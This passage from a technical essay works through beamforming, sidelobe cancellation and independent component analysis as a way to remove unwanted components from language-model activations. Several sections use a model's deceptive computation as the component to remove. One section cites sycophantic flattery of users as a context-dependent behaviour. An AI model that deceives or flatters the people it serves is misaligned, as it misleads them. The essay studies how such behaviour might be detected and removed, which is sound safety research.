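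1. A fixed beam, with weights $w_q = a/(a^H a)$, passes the wanted signal at full strength together with some interference. Its output, $d = w_q^H h$, serves as the primary input.
2. A *blocking matrix* $B$ combines the sensors in $M - 1$ ways, each of which gives zero for the wanted signal: $B^H a = 0$. For ten microphones facing the source, the differences between neighbouring microphones will do. The outputs $z = B^H h$ are the references.
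3. A canceller subtracts from $d$ the weighted sum of the references that minimises the output power.

The canceller's weights, $w_a = (B^H R B)^{-1} B^H R\, w_q$, are the Wiener solution for the references $z$ and the primary input $d$. The canceller needs no constraint of its own to protect the wanted signal, because the references contain none of that signal.

In two dimensions, the blocking matrix is a single vector at right angles to $p$, such as $b = (0.8, -0.6)$. For an activation with wanted strength $t$ and unwanted strength $u$, the fixed beam gives $t + 0.6u$ and the reference is $0.8u$. If $t$ and $u$ vary independently, the Wiener weight is 0.75. Subtracting the weighted reference from the fixed beam gives $t + 0.6u - 0.75 \times 0.8u = t$, which removes the unwanted component completely and leaves the wanted one unchanged.

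A clean reference can be made from the same activation that needs cleaning if the wanted direction is known exactly. But useful computation in a language model surely occupies more than one direction. To protect several directions, the method replaces $a$ with a matrix $C$ whose columns are those directions, and requires $B^H C = 0$. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 protected directions, 3,596 references remain.

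Anything missing from $C$ becomes part of the reference. Suppose two parts of the wanted computation have a correlation of 0.9, and only one of them is protected by being in $C$. If little else obscures the unprotected part, the canceller uses it to predict the protected part and removes 81% of the protected part's power. The unprotected part doesn't appear in the output, because a beamformer returns only the strengths of the protected directions. This is enough for people listening to a pilot, who want one voice, but a model's later layers may depend on thousands of pieces of information from the same vector.

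### What a small error in the response does

Now suppose that the weights use an assumed response $\tilde a$ that differs slightly from the true $a$, both scaled to length 1. To isolate the effect, let there be no interference, only the wanted signal and noise that is equally strong in every direction. Let $x$ be the array signal-to-noise ratio, which is the wanted signal's power divided by the noise power in any one direction. (In an array whose sensors are equally sensitive, it is $M$ times the ratio at a single sensor.) Then $R$ is proportional to $I + x\,aa^H$, and

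$$R^{-1}\tilde a \;\propto\; \tilde a - \frac{x}{1+x}\,(a^H \tilde a)\, a$$

Let $c$ be the size of the cosine $a^H\tilde a$. These weights multiply the wanted signal by $c/(1+x)$, and their squared length, which sets the noise power, is $1 - c^2 + c^2/(1+x)^2$. The output signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{out}} = \frac{x\,c^2}{(1+x)^2(1-c^2) + c^2} = \frac{c^2}{x(1-c^2) + 2(1-c^2) + 1/x}$$

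If the weights instead come from the covariance of the noise alone, the ratio is simply $x\,c^2$.

| Array ratio $x$ | Noise-only covariance, $c^2 = 0.99$ | Signal in covariance, $c^2 = 0.9999$ | Signal in covariance, $c^2 = 0.99$ | Signal in covariance, $c^2 = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 99 | 49 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

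With a squared cosine of 0.99, the error hardly matters at $x = 1$. At $x = 100$ it reduces the output ratio from 99 to 0.96, so a signal a hundred times stronger comes out no cleaner than at $x = 1$. The output ratio peaks at $x = 1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 10 here, and falls as the wanted signal gets stronger than that.

In the sidelobe canceller, signal that leaks into the references cancels part of the wanted signal. At $x = 100$ and $c^2 = 0.99$, the fixed beam collects 99% of the signal power. The blocking matrix lets the other 1% into the references, where its power is 1, the same as the noise power in that direction. Because the canceller minimizes total output power, it puts a weight of about 5 on this leaked copy. That halves the signal's amplitude, reducing its power from 99 to 25, and raises the noise power from 1 to 26. Total output power falls from 100 to about 50.

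At $x = 1$ the leaked signal has a power of only 0.01. The reference is almost all noise, so the weight stays near 0.1, since a larger weight would add more power than it removed. Strong signals are cancelled most because their leakage is largest relative to the noise in the reference. For large $x$ the output ratio approaches $1/(x(1-c^2))$, the reciprocal of the signal-to-noise ratio in the reference, as it did for the microphone that picked up the pilot's voice.

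Wang, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *A robust generalized sidelobe canceller via steering vector estimation*, distinguish two harms from a wrong response. The fixed beam points slightly off target and collects less signal, and the blocking matrix lets some signal into the references. In this example, the off-target beam loses 1% of the signal power, while the signal leaking into the references reduces the output ratio by a factor of 103.

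A squared cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 5.7 degrees between the two vectors, but the physical aiming error that produces it can be far smaller. For ten sensors half a wavelength apart and facing the source, it is about 0.6 degrees. For forty sensors aimed at 15 degrees when the signal comes from 16, the squared cosine is only 0.68. Vorobyov lists many other causes of mismatch, including poor calibration, bent antennas and distorted wavefronts. Hidri and colleagues add that echoes in a room bring the wanted voice to the microphones from directions that the blocking matrix doesn't cover. *Training and signal cancellation in adaptive radar* describes an array that cancels the radar target it was meant to detect. *Sensitivity analysis of MVDR and MPDR beamformers* (Ehrenberg, Gannot and colleagues, 2010) derives the output ratio under aiming errors for arrays that receive several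 sources, both for weights that use the full covariance and for those that use only interference and noise.

Sampling error limits how accurately a researcher can estimate the wanted direction in an activation. Suppose the estimate is a contrast direction, computed from $n$ examples that use the wanted computation and $n$ that don't. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of the sampling error is at right angles to the true contrast, so the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about $n\cdot\text{SNR}/(1 + n\cdot\text{SNR})$, where SNR is Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio of squared contrast length to total variance. If SNR is 0.1, a squared cosine of 0.99 takes about 1,000 examples of each kind, and keeping half of the achievable output ratio at $x = 100$ takes about 100,000. These figures count only sampling error. If the two sets also differ in something besides the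 wanted computation, more examples won't remove the error this causes.

### Interference that resembles the signal

An exact response to the wanted signal doesn't protect it from interference that is correlated with it. In their 1982 analysis of antennas, Widrow and colleagues describe a beamformer that receives a sine wave from the direction it is aimed at and another of the same frequency from a jammer elsewhere. The constraint holds the gain on the wanted wave at 1. If the jammer's amplitude is ten times as large, the beamformer can admit the jammer with a gain of 0.1 and the opposite phase, which cancels the wanted wave. The output power is then zero, the lowest possible, and every constraint is satisfied.

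Blocking the wanted signal doesn't stop the subtraction from removing part of it when the jammer and the signal are correlated. The blocking matrix removes whatever arrives in the pattern $a$, so the reference contains only the jammer, but the jammer's waveform is still correlated with the signal's. If the noise is negligible, a correlation of $r$ means that the subtraction removes a fraction $r^2$ of the signal power, as it does with a perfectly clean reference microphone.

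Belardinelli, Ortiz and Braun (2012) tested the effect with real hardware in *Source Activity Correlation Effects on LCMV Beamformers in a Realistic Measurement Environment*. In magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, neuroscientists aim a minimum-variance beamformer at one point after another and map the output power. Belardinelli and colleagues replaced the head with an acrylic sphere of salt water containing small current sources at known positions. They ran two sources at a time, 3 or 1.5 centimetres apart, with signals centred on 10 hertz and correlations of about 0.15, 0.55 or 0.95. Each recording had 100 active stretches of 0.8 seconds and 100 silent ones for comparison.

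| Correlation | Position errors, sources 3 cm apart | Position errors, sources 1.5 cm apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 and 5 mm | 5 and 10 mm |
| 0.55 | 11 and 9 mm | 5 and 7 mm |
| 0.95 | 15 and 12 mm | no separate peaks |

The map had a 5-millimetre grid, so the differences between the first two rows amount to about one grid step. At the highest correlation, the two sources 3 centimetres apart remained distinguishable, but the beamformer recovered only 10 to 15% of the power it recovered at the lowest. The simple formula, which ignores noise and the experiment's 15% diagonal loading (a remedy discussed below), predicts about 10%, from $(1 - 0.95^2)/(1 - 0.15^2)$. The two sources 1.5 centimetres apart merged into one at the highest correlation. Even at the lowest, the map showed only half the power of one of them, because nearby sources produce similar patterns across the sensors.

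Belardinelli and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a correlation of 0.55 is already high for activity in brain networks and did little damage. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a loss of 30% at that correlation. Deceptive and honest computation could easily be more correlated than that, because a model has to process the same question whether it lies or not. Nobody has measured this correlation for a component known to be the deceptive one, so the size of the loss is unknown.

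Fast adaptation can also cut notches in an array's output when the wanted signal and the interference are uncorrelated. Widrow and colleagues gave a four-sensor array a wanted signal and an unrelated jamming tone. After the weights settled, the measured gain towards the jammer was 40 decibels below the gain towards the signal, which was flat across all frequencies. By this usual test the beamformer was working perfectly, but its output had a deep notch around the jammer's frequency, which the test missed because it used frozen weights.

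### Limiting the weights

*Diagonal loading* is the oldest remedy. It adds a constant to every diagonal entry of $R$ before computing the weights, as if each sensor were noisier than it is. This penalises the large weights that signal cancellation requires. In the formula for a wrong response, a loading of $g$ times the noise power replaces $(1+x)^2$ with $(1 + x/(1+g))^2$. The traditional choice is twice the noise power, which raises the output ratio in the example from 0.96 to 7.7. A loading of 10 times the noise power raises it to 49, and 100 times raises it to 96, close to the limit of 99.

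But heavy loading weakens the defence against real interference. Suppose $a$ is known exactly, and an interferer has 1,000 times the noise power and a pattern whose squared cosine with $a$ is 0.1. Almost none of it reaches the output without loading, but with a loading of 100, the interference in the output is about as strong as the noise. Loading therefore works best when the interference is much stronger than the leaked signal, and engineers need to know roughly how strong both are to choose the loading level.

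Activations probably don't satisfy that condition. If the wanted component has a hundred times the power of the unwanted one and the squared cosine is 0.99, the wanted power that leaks into the reference equals the unwanted power. Loading acts the same way on components of equal strength, so a level that protects the wanted component from subtraction will largely protect the unwanted one too.

Engineers can also widen the constraint. They may require full gain for several responses around the assumed one, which protects the signal if it arrives from slightly to the side. Each extra requirement uses up one of the $M$ adjustable weights, and an array with few sensors soon has none left to cancel interference. The *worst-case* design covers every response within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the assumed one. It requires

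$$w^H \tilde a \;\ge\; 1 + \varepsilon \|w\|$$

which again penalises large weights. If $\tilde a$ has length 1, covering squared cosines down to 0.99 takes $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and no weights can satisfy the requirement once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1. Someone has to supply a trustworthy value of $\varepsilon$. A related problem is protecting several wanted sources whose responses are all uncertain, which *Distributionally Robust Linearly Constrained Minimum Variance Beamforming Under Steering-Vector Mismatch* (2026) addresses.

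Wang and colleagues estimate the true response instead. They look for the response that gives the most output power, but search only a known range of angles because a wider search could pick an interferer. For an activation, the equivalent of that range would be a small family of directions known to include the wanted one and exclude the unwanted one.

A model's activations have many coordinates, so running out of weights is less of a worry than overlap between the protected and unwanted directions. If the protected directions together span the unwanted one, the constraints make it impossible to remove. Neuroscientists face a similar limit when they add constraints to suppress known sources. In *Improving the Nulling Beamformer Using Subspace Suppression*, Rana, Hämäläinen and Vaina (2018) note that such constraints work only when the researcher can name the regions involved, and that signals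 in different parts of the cortex are always correlated to some degree. When two regions produce overlapping patterns, the constraints can remove much of both signals. In simulations with regions 2 centimetres apart, using more than two components to describe each region made the separation worse.

### Training without the wanted signal

The most effective remedy is to compute $R$ from data that contain the interference and noise but not the wanted signal. The only loss from a wrong response is then the factor $c^2$, and correlation does no harm because it can't affect the weights. Some radars can collect such data, but Lee and Wu (2005) note in *A Robust Adaptive Generalized Sidelobe Canceller With Decision Feedback* that wireless receivers usually can't.

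Vorobyov's rule is that with at least twice as many samples as sensors, estimating $R$ loses at most 3 decibels on average, or half the output ratio. For an activation with 4,096 entries, that means 8,192 examples of the unwanted component without the wanted computation. With suitable loading, the number of samples need only match the number of interferers, which could be very few. The amount of data needed is therefore a smaller obstacle than the apparent lack of pauses in the wanted computation.

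When engineers have no signal-free data, they can imitate it in three ways. All three rely on facts about arrays or radio that have no obvious counterpart in a language model.

Lee and Wu use the fact that a digital transmitter sends only a few possible symbols, four in their case. Their receiver estimates which symbol it received, reconstructs the wanted signal from that estimate and subtracts it from the error that drives the adaptation. Removing the wanted signal then no longer reduces the error. To apply this method to activations, a researcher would need an independent prediction of the wanted part of an activation, and would hardly need the canceller if that prediction were good.

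The second method, which Widrow and colleagues attribute to Duvall, uses two beamformers. The first receives the differences between neighbouring sensors, which contain no wanted signal, and adapts its weights to cancel the jammer. The second applies copies of those weights to the original readings. When the weights adapted over about 20 samples, the distortion from an ordinary beamformer had a quarter of the signal's power, while the distortion from the two-part design was 110 decibels below the signal. Copying the weights works because the sensors are evenly spaced, so the differences preserve the jammer's pattern from one sensor to the next. The coordinates of an activation have no such spacing, so weights that cancel a component after blocking generally won't cancel it in the original vector.

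The third method, *covariance reconstruction*, starts from a map of how much power arrives from each direction. It leaves out the range of angles around the wanted signal and builds an artificial covariance from the rest. This requires knowing how the antennas would respond to a source at any angle, which can be calculated from their positions. For a language model, the equivalent would be a catalogue of the directions of all the unwanted components.

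*Worst-Case and Covariance-Reconstruction Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that reconstruction and the worst-case design, which engineers long treated as rivals, are the same optimisation problem with different inputs. If the worst-case formula receives the reconstructed covariance and a matching uncertainty set, it produces exactly the same beamformer as reconstruction. Signal cancellation therefore comes from the inputs, above all from a covariance that contains the wanted signal, and not from the worst-case formula itself.

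In simulations with forty antennas, two strong interferers and errors in the assumed directions, the usual worst-case inputs lost about 10 decibels at high signal strength, while the reconstructed inputs came very close to the best possible result. The gap depends partly on the choice of $\varepsilon$, which was close to the largest feasible value. When the errors were in the antennas' gains and phases instead, the map of directions was wrong. Reconstruction then fell about 7 decibels short of the optimum, and for weak signals the worst-case inputs did better. A better algorithm for activations would presumably face the same limit, since the result depends on prior knowledge of the wanted and unwanted components.

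### Breaking the correlation

Widrow and colleagues proposed one remedy, *spatial dither*, which changes the interference itself by moving the whole array at random, at right angles to the direction of the wanted source. The motion leaves waves from that source unchanged but scrambles all others, so a jammer's tone no longer matches the signal and can't cancel it. They called the simplest version the "3/4-in plywood" approach, after an imagined board with the antennas fixed to it. In a simulation, shifting the board every 20 samples greatly reduced the signal loss, though some distortion remained.

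Of the remedies, dither seems the easiest to imitate in a language model, because researchers control the input. They could keep a question and its facts fixed while varying the model's reason to mislead, much as Ren and colleagues did to detect lies. Over many variations, the deceptive component should become less correlated with the computation about the facts. The array's geometry ensures that moving the board leaves the wanted signal unchanged, but varying the reason to mislead may change the wanted computation, because each new reason is also new text that the model has to process, and some of that processing is wanted.

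## When can mixed components be separated without a reference?

*Blind source separation* works from the mixture alone, without the measurement of the interference that noise cancelling needs or the direction of the wanted signal that beamforming needs. It assumes that the components vary independently or differ in some other statistical way. A method of this kind proved more robust than the noise canceller at isolating the fetal heartbeat. In activations, it might find the direction of an unwanted component that nobody has labelled.

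The standard model is

$$x = A s = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots$$

The vector $x$ holds the readings of $n$ sensors, or the $n$ entries of an activation, each with its average subtracted. Each source has a strength $s_j$ that varies between examples and a fixed pattern $a_j$, which is a column of the *mixing matrix* $A$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the columns are $p$ and $q$, and the sources are the wanted strength $t$ and the unwanted strength $u$. Both $A$ and $s$ are unknown.

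Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that some ambiguity is unavoidable. Doubling a column and halving its source leaves the readings unchanged, and so does listing the sources in a different order. The scale doesn't matter for subtraction, because an edit subtracts the product $a_j s_j$, which stays the same. The order matters more, because a blind method returns a list of components without names, and someone still has to find out which one is unwanted.

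### What covariance leaves open

Scale every source to a variance of 1. If the sources are uncorrelated, the covariance of the readings is $C = AA^\top$. Now take any rotation $Q$, and replace $A$ with $AQ^\top$ and $s$ with $Qs$. The readings are the same as before, the new sources are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and the covariance is

$$AQ^\top Q A^\top = AA^\top$$

Covariance therefore can't distinguish the true sources from any rotated version of them. This leaves one angle undetermined with two readings and $n(n-1)/2$ angles with $n$ readings, or about 8.4 million for an activation with 4,096 entries.

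Principal component analysis selects one separation by choosing directions at right angles to each other. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, notes that this imposes independence only "up to the second order", meaning that it removes correlation but no other dependence. If $t$ and $u$ both have a variance of 1, the principal directions in the example are $p+q$ and $p-q$, and the strengths along them are proportional to $t+u$ and $t-u$. The larger principal component therefore mixes the wanted and unwanted components equally. Projecting it out removes 80% of the power of each, as it did when a confounded contrast gave the same direction.

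Principal components are still useful as a first step. Once each has been rescaled to a variance of 1 (called *whitening*), the only mixing left to undo is a rotation.

### Why non-Gaussian sources can be separated

Comon's method, *independent component analysis* (ICA), looks for outputs that are independent, not just uncorrelated. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, including its spread or extreme values. Comon proved that requiring independence usually determines the rotation. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state the theorem for $n$ independent, non-constant sources and an invertible $n \times n$ mixing matrix. The readings then determine the matrix, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

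To see where the Gaussian condition comes from, suppose an algorithm has whitened a mixture of two sources and returns

$$y_1 = \cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2, \qquad y_2 = -\sin\theta\, s_1 + \cos\theta\, s_2$$

These outputs are uncorrelated at every angle $\theta$. But by the *Darmois–Skitovich theorem*, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, both sources appear in both outputs, so the outputs can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. If at most one source is Gaussian, the outputs are therefore independent only at multiples of 90 degrees, where they are the original sources, possibly swapped or with a sign reversed. The same argument works for more than two sources, because if a rotation does more than reorder the sources or flip their signs,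 at least two sources each appear in more than one output.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives a shorter proof for sources whose log-densities have continuous second derivatives. For two sources, it takes a few lines. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are too, the logarithm of the joint density splits into a sum in both coordinate systems:

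$$f_1(y_1) + f_2(y_2) = g_1(s_1) + g_2(s_2)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $y_1$ and then $y_2$ makes the left side zero and the right side $\sin\theta\cos\theta\,[g_2''(s_2) - g_1''(s_1)]$. Unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, $g_1''(s_1)$ must equal $g_2''(s_2)$ for all values of $s_1$ and $s_2$, so both are constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and only Gaussian distributions have parabolic log-densities.

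### Finding the angle

An algorithm needs something it can measure to find the right rotation. One choice is the *excess kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and $-1.2$ for a uniform distribution. If independent sources have variance 1, the output $y_1$ has an excess kurtosis of

$$\text{kurt}(y_1) = \cos^4\theta\;\text{kurt}(s_1) + \sin^4\theta\;\text{kurt}(s_2)$$

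| Angle $\theta$ | Two uniform sources | One uniform, one Gaussian | Two Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | −1.04 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.20 | 0 | 0 |

Two uniform sources fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square moves its corners, so its original orientation can be found. Two Gaussian sources form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. With one of each, the uniform source's direction can still be found, and the Gaussian source must lie at right angles to it.

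The principal components in the $p$ and $q$ example, $t+u$ and $t-u$, are the 45-degree case. If $t$ and $u$ are uniform, each principal component has an excess kurtosis of $-0.6$. Rotating the whitened axes until the excess kurtosis reaches $-1.2$ recovers $t$ and $u$, along with the columns $p$ and $q$. Subtracting $u\,q$ then leaves exactly $t\,p$, which is the oblique projection that previously required knowing $p$.

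The theorem assumes unlimited data, but a source that is the sum of many small independent parts is so close to Gaussian that detecting the difference takes many examples. If the source consists of 100 equal uniform parts, its excess kurtosis is only $-0.012$. An estimate of this from $m$ examples has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{24/m}$, so it takes about 170,000 examples just to make the error as small as the kurtosis itself. The wanted part of an activation may well be this close to Gaussian, since it combines many separate pieces of information.

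A source can have an excess kurtosis of 0 without being Gaussian. Forré gives the example of a variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. A behaviour that is simply on or off also has an excess kurtosis of 0 if it is on in about 21% of examples. Algorithms that use other measures of non-Gaussianity can handle this case. If the behaviour is on in 1% of examples, its excess kurtosis is about 95, so rare behaviours should be much easier to find using kurtosis, provided the data contain enough instances of them.

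### Separating one component from everything else

Subtraction only requires identifying the unwanted source, not every source in the mixture. Forré proves that the columns of the mixing matrix belonging to non-Gaussian sources are unique even if everything else in the mixture is Gaussian, with any covariance. The Gaussian part may then be impossible to divide into its true sources, but subtracting a non-Gaussian source doesn't require dividing it.

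Suppose that $x = u\,q + g$, where $u$ is non-Gaussian and independent of the Gaussian vector $g$. Because $g$ contributes nothing to the fourth-order statistic, the excess kurtosis of a weighted sum $w^\top x$ is proportional to

$$\frac{(w^\top q)^4}{(w^\top C\, w)^2}$$

This is largest at $w = C^{-1}q$, up to scale. These are the Capon weights from beamforming, aimed at the unwanted component. The algorithm finds these weights without knowing $q$, by searching for the most non-Gaussian weighted sum, and can then compute $q$ as $Cw$.

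Even when the unwanted direction $q$ is known exactly, the estimate of its strength $u$ can include some of the wanted activity $g$. With $w$ scaled so that $w^\top q = 1$, the estimate is $u + w^\top g$. Subtracting it along $q$ removes all of $u$, but also removes $w^\top g$ from the wanted part. No other weighted sum that fully captures $u$ has less of this leakage, but the leakage is zero only if there is a direction in which $u$ is present and $g$ is absent.

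The wanted part can be non-Gaussian, and its pieces can depend on each other. In *independent subspace analysis*, which Forré describes, the sources form groups that are independent of one another, while the sources within a group may be related in any way. The data then determine each group's subspace but not the axes within it. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle. If the days are spread evenly enough, a point's two coordinates are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, and rotating the axes barely changes their joint distribution. ICA could separate the circle's plane from other content, but no pair of axes within the plane would be the correct one.

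A blind method can identify the unwanted component's direction up to scale if that component forms a group of its own. But if honest and deceptive uses of a fact belong to the same group, the method can only return the whole group, and subtracting it removes the fact too.

### When the unwanted component depends on the wanted one

Everything so far requires $u$ to be independent of the wanted part. A behaviour that responds to its context breaks this assumption. For example, a sycophantic model flatters people who have expressed an opinion, so the strength of the flattery depends on what the model represents about the user. The two may be dependent even if their correlation is zero.

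The damage is easy to calculate when $t$ and $u$ are correlated. Let both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$. Independent outputs are uncorrelated, so they can't be $t$ and $u$. An algorithm may return $u$ and whatever part of $t$ is uncorrelated with it, in which case the mixture becomes

$$x = (q + r\,p)\,u + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;p\,e$$

where $e$ is that remaining part of $t$, scaled to a variance of 1. Subtracting the $u$ component removes a fraction $r^2$ of the wanted power, exactly as a perfectly clean reference microphone did. Alternatively, the algorithm may return $t$ and the part of $u$ that is uncorrelated with it. The wanted component then survives in full, but a fraction $r^2$ of the unwanted power remains. At a correlation of 0.5, the choice is between losing 25% of one and keeping 25% of the other, or something in between. The data don't show which answer is right, because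 the assumption that would have decided it is false.

### Differences over time and between conditions

Covariance alone can separate even Gaussian sources if they change over time in different ways. Compare each whitened reading with the readings one step later. If the sources are uncorrelated with each other at both moments, the resulting matrix is

$$E[y(k)\,y(k+1)^\top] = Q D\, Q^\top$$

where $D$ is diagonal and holds each source's correlation with its own next value. The eigenvectors of this matrix give the rotation, as long as the entries of $D$ differ.

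Suppose two sources have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 with their next values. After a 45-degree rotation, the two outputs are uncorrelated at the same moment, but the covariance between one output and the next value of the other is 0.2. Rotating the axes until this covariance is zero recovers the sources. If both correlations were 0.7, the covariance would be zero at every angle, and the method would fail. Requiring the correlations to differ is a weaker condition than the one for using a delayed copy as the reference, where one component must become unpredictable while the other stays predictable. In a language model, the steps would be token positions, and a tendency to deceive would have to persist for longer or shorter than the topic, the language and the other wanted components.

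Differences between conditions work similarly. Suppose a researcher collects activations under two conditions in which the columns of $A$ stay the same but the variances of the sources change. The covariances are $C_1 = AD_1A^\top$ and $C_2 = AD_2A^\top$, so

$$C_2 C_1^{-1} = A\,(D_2 D_1^{-1})\,A^{-1}$$

The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of $A$, and its eigenvalues are the ratios by which the variances changed.

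This method can succeed where a contrast direction fails. In the confounded example, both strengths were higher in the dishonest answers, so the contrast pointed along $p+q$. If the dishonest condition also doubles the variance of $t$ and quadruples that of $u$, the eigenvectors are $p$, with eigenvalue 2, and $q$, with eigenvalue 4. If both variances quadruple instead, the product is 4 times the identity matrix, and its eigenvectors don't identify $p$ or $q$. The two strengths also have to be uncorrelated within each condition. This is a weaker requirement than being uncorrelated overall, because it allows both averages to rise together.

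### More sources than readings

A language model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but the columns of $A$ can still be identifiable. Wang and Seigal show that, with $n$ readings, the columns of almost every mixing matrix are unique up to order and scale if there are at most $n(n-1)/2$ sources and at most one is Gaussian. For activations with 4,096 entries, the limit is about 8.4 million sources. If no source is Gaussian, the columns are identifiable for any number of sources, as long as no two columns are parallel.

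In this setting, unlike the previous one, a single Gaussian source can make it impossible to recover every column from the readings. In one of Wang and Seigal's examples, two readings contain two non-Gaussian sources with columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a Gaussian source with column $(1,1)$. Another set of independent sources, with the same non-Gaussian columns but a Gaussian column of $(1,2)$, produces exactly the same distribution of readings.

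The bigger problem for subtraction is that identifying the columns no longer gives the strengths. Take the same three columns, so that $x_1 = s_1 + s_3$ and $x_2 = s_2 + s_3$. Raising $s_3$ by 1 and lowering $s_1$ and $s_2$ by 1 changes neither reading, so two numbers can't determine all three strengths. If the sources are independent with variance 1, the best linear estimate of $s_3$ is

$$\hat s_3 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{3} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + 2s_3}{3}$$

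Subtracting this estimate from the first reading leaves $\tfrac{2}{3}s_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}s_3$. A third of the unwanted amplitude remains, a third of the wanted amplitude is gone, and some of $s_2$ has appeared in a reading that didn't contain it. These errors occur even though the direction to remove is known exactly. A better estimate needs further assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that only a few sources are active at once.

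### Nonlinear mixing

The linear theory assumes that a source always adds the same pattern to the activation. If the readings are instead $x = f(s)$ for an unknown nonlinear function $f$, assuming that the sources are independent is not nearly enough to recover them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that a nonlinear mixture always has infinitely many decompositions into independent components, most of them unrelated to the true sources.

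A construction that goes back to Darmois turns any pair of continuous readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into two independent variables. For a given example, let $z_1$ be the fraction of examples with a smaller $x_1$. Then, among examples with the same $x_1$, let $z_2$ be the fraction with a smaller $x_2$. Both variables are uniform between 0 and 1, and they are independent because $z_2$ has the same distribution whatever $x_1$ is. But $z_1$ is only a rescaled version of $x_1$, so if $x_1$ mixed honest and deceptive computation, $z_1$ does too.

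Later work restored identifiability by adding an observed *auxiliary variable*, such as a time index or an experimental condition. The sources must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently different ways. Forré summarises the main results. Hyvärinen and Morioka used the label of a time segment as the auxiliary variable in 2016 and the previous time point in 2017. Khemakhem and colleagues unified the results in 2020 with a neural network, the identifiable variational autoencoder. These methods recover the sources, except that their order remains unknown and each may be transformed separately. The eigenvector calculation with two conditions is a related but simpler linear method.

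Researchers can also restrict the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021 to assume that small changes in different sources move the readings in perpendicular directions. This assumption rules out Darmois's construction without needing an auxiliary variable, but nobody has shown that it makes the sources fully identifiable. It also seems a poor fit for activations, where different concepts often have overlapping directions.

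For deception, a natural auxiliary variable would be the strength of the reason the prompt gives the model to mislead. Varying this strength could also imitate spatial dither, but when it serves as an auxiliary variable, the wanted computation may change with it too, provided that its distribution changes differently from that of the deceptive component. The mixing function still has to stay the same, so the guarantee no longer applies if a reason to lie leads the model to represent the facts in a new way.

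### Removing eye movements from brain recordings

Neuroscientists have for decades used both a contaminated reference and blind separation to remove eye signals from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Brain activity measures a few microvolts there. The front of the eyeball is positively charged relative to the back, so turning the eye shifts the voltage across the head. In a blink, the eyelid slides over the charged front of the eye and produces about 100 microvolts at the forehead. The eye muscles add a brief spike as a movement begins.

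The traditional way to remove eye artifacts from EEG is regression. Electrodes near the eyes provide a vertical and a horizontal eye channel, and a least-squares fit determines how much of each to subtract from every scalp electrode. This is a noise canceller with fixed weights, and its reference channels also pick up brain activity. ICA instead decomposes all the channels together, removes the components that come from the eyes and recombines the rest.

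Plöchl, Ossandón and König compared the two methods in *Combining EEG and eye tracking* (2012). They recorded 14 people using 64 electrodes and a camera that tracked one eye 500 times a second. In half the trials, participants moved their eyes to a pattern of contracting rings. In the other half, the rings appeared where they were already looking, which showed the brain's response without a large eye movement. Before the main task, each person made several hundred eye movements and blinks on request. The researchers used these recordings to fit the regression weights and also added the recordings to the data for ICA.

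Regression over-corrected blinks and under-corrected eye movements at the back of the head. To see why, suppose a blink reaches an electrode at 5% of its strength in the vertical eye channel, and an eye rotation at 15%. A compromise weight of 10% then subtracts twice as much of the blink as it should and leaves a third of the rotation. A third reference channel, meant to capture the eyelids, made most results worse. Plöchl and colleagues suspect it contained too much brain activity because it used electrodes at the temples.

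ICA could treat eyelids and eye rotation as separate sources. It removed the signals from both in the averaged recordings and reduced the muscle spike by about 75%, while the response to the rings remained clearly visible. The spike was harder to isolate, perhaps because it is very short and comes from several muscles. The decomposition also depended on the data containing enough eye movements, and it was worse on another dataset with fewer and smaller movements.

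To check whether the correction had removed brain activity, Plöchl and colleagues compared the data before and after correction in trials where the eyes stayed on the rings. The two differed from 198 milliseconds after the rings appeared. When they left out trials with detectable tiny eye movements, the difference shrank and began at 278 milliseconds, and its pattern across the scalp resembled that of the muscle spike. They concluded that the correction had mostly removed signals from tiny eye movements that the camera had missed. This is reasonable, but some brain activity may still have been lost, because nobody can record the uncontaminated brain signal for comparison.

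The decomposition gave 896 components across all participants, without indicating which came from the eyes. When two experts saw only maps of the components' patterns on the scalp, they identified 36 and 41 as coming from the eyes. With three example trials per component they identified 52 and 53, and with all the trials they agreed on the same 67. An automatic rule based on eye-tracker data flagged any component whose variance was at least 10% higher during eye movements than between them. It found 64 of the 67, along with 7 that the experts had not chosen.

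The eye tracker also provides a reference signal, but the method uses it only to choose among components that ICA has already separated. Because the method never subtracts this signal, the signal doesn't have to match the electrical interference in shape or size. An imperfect reference does much less harm in this role. It may lead someone to delete the wrong component, but it doesn't leak brain activity into every estimate.

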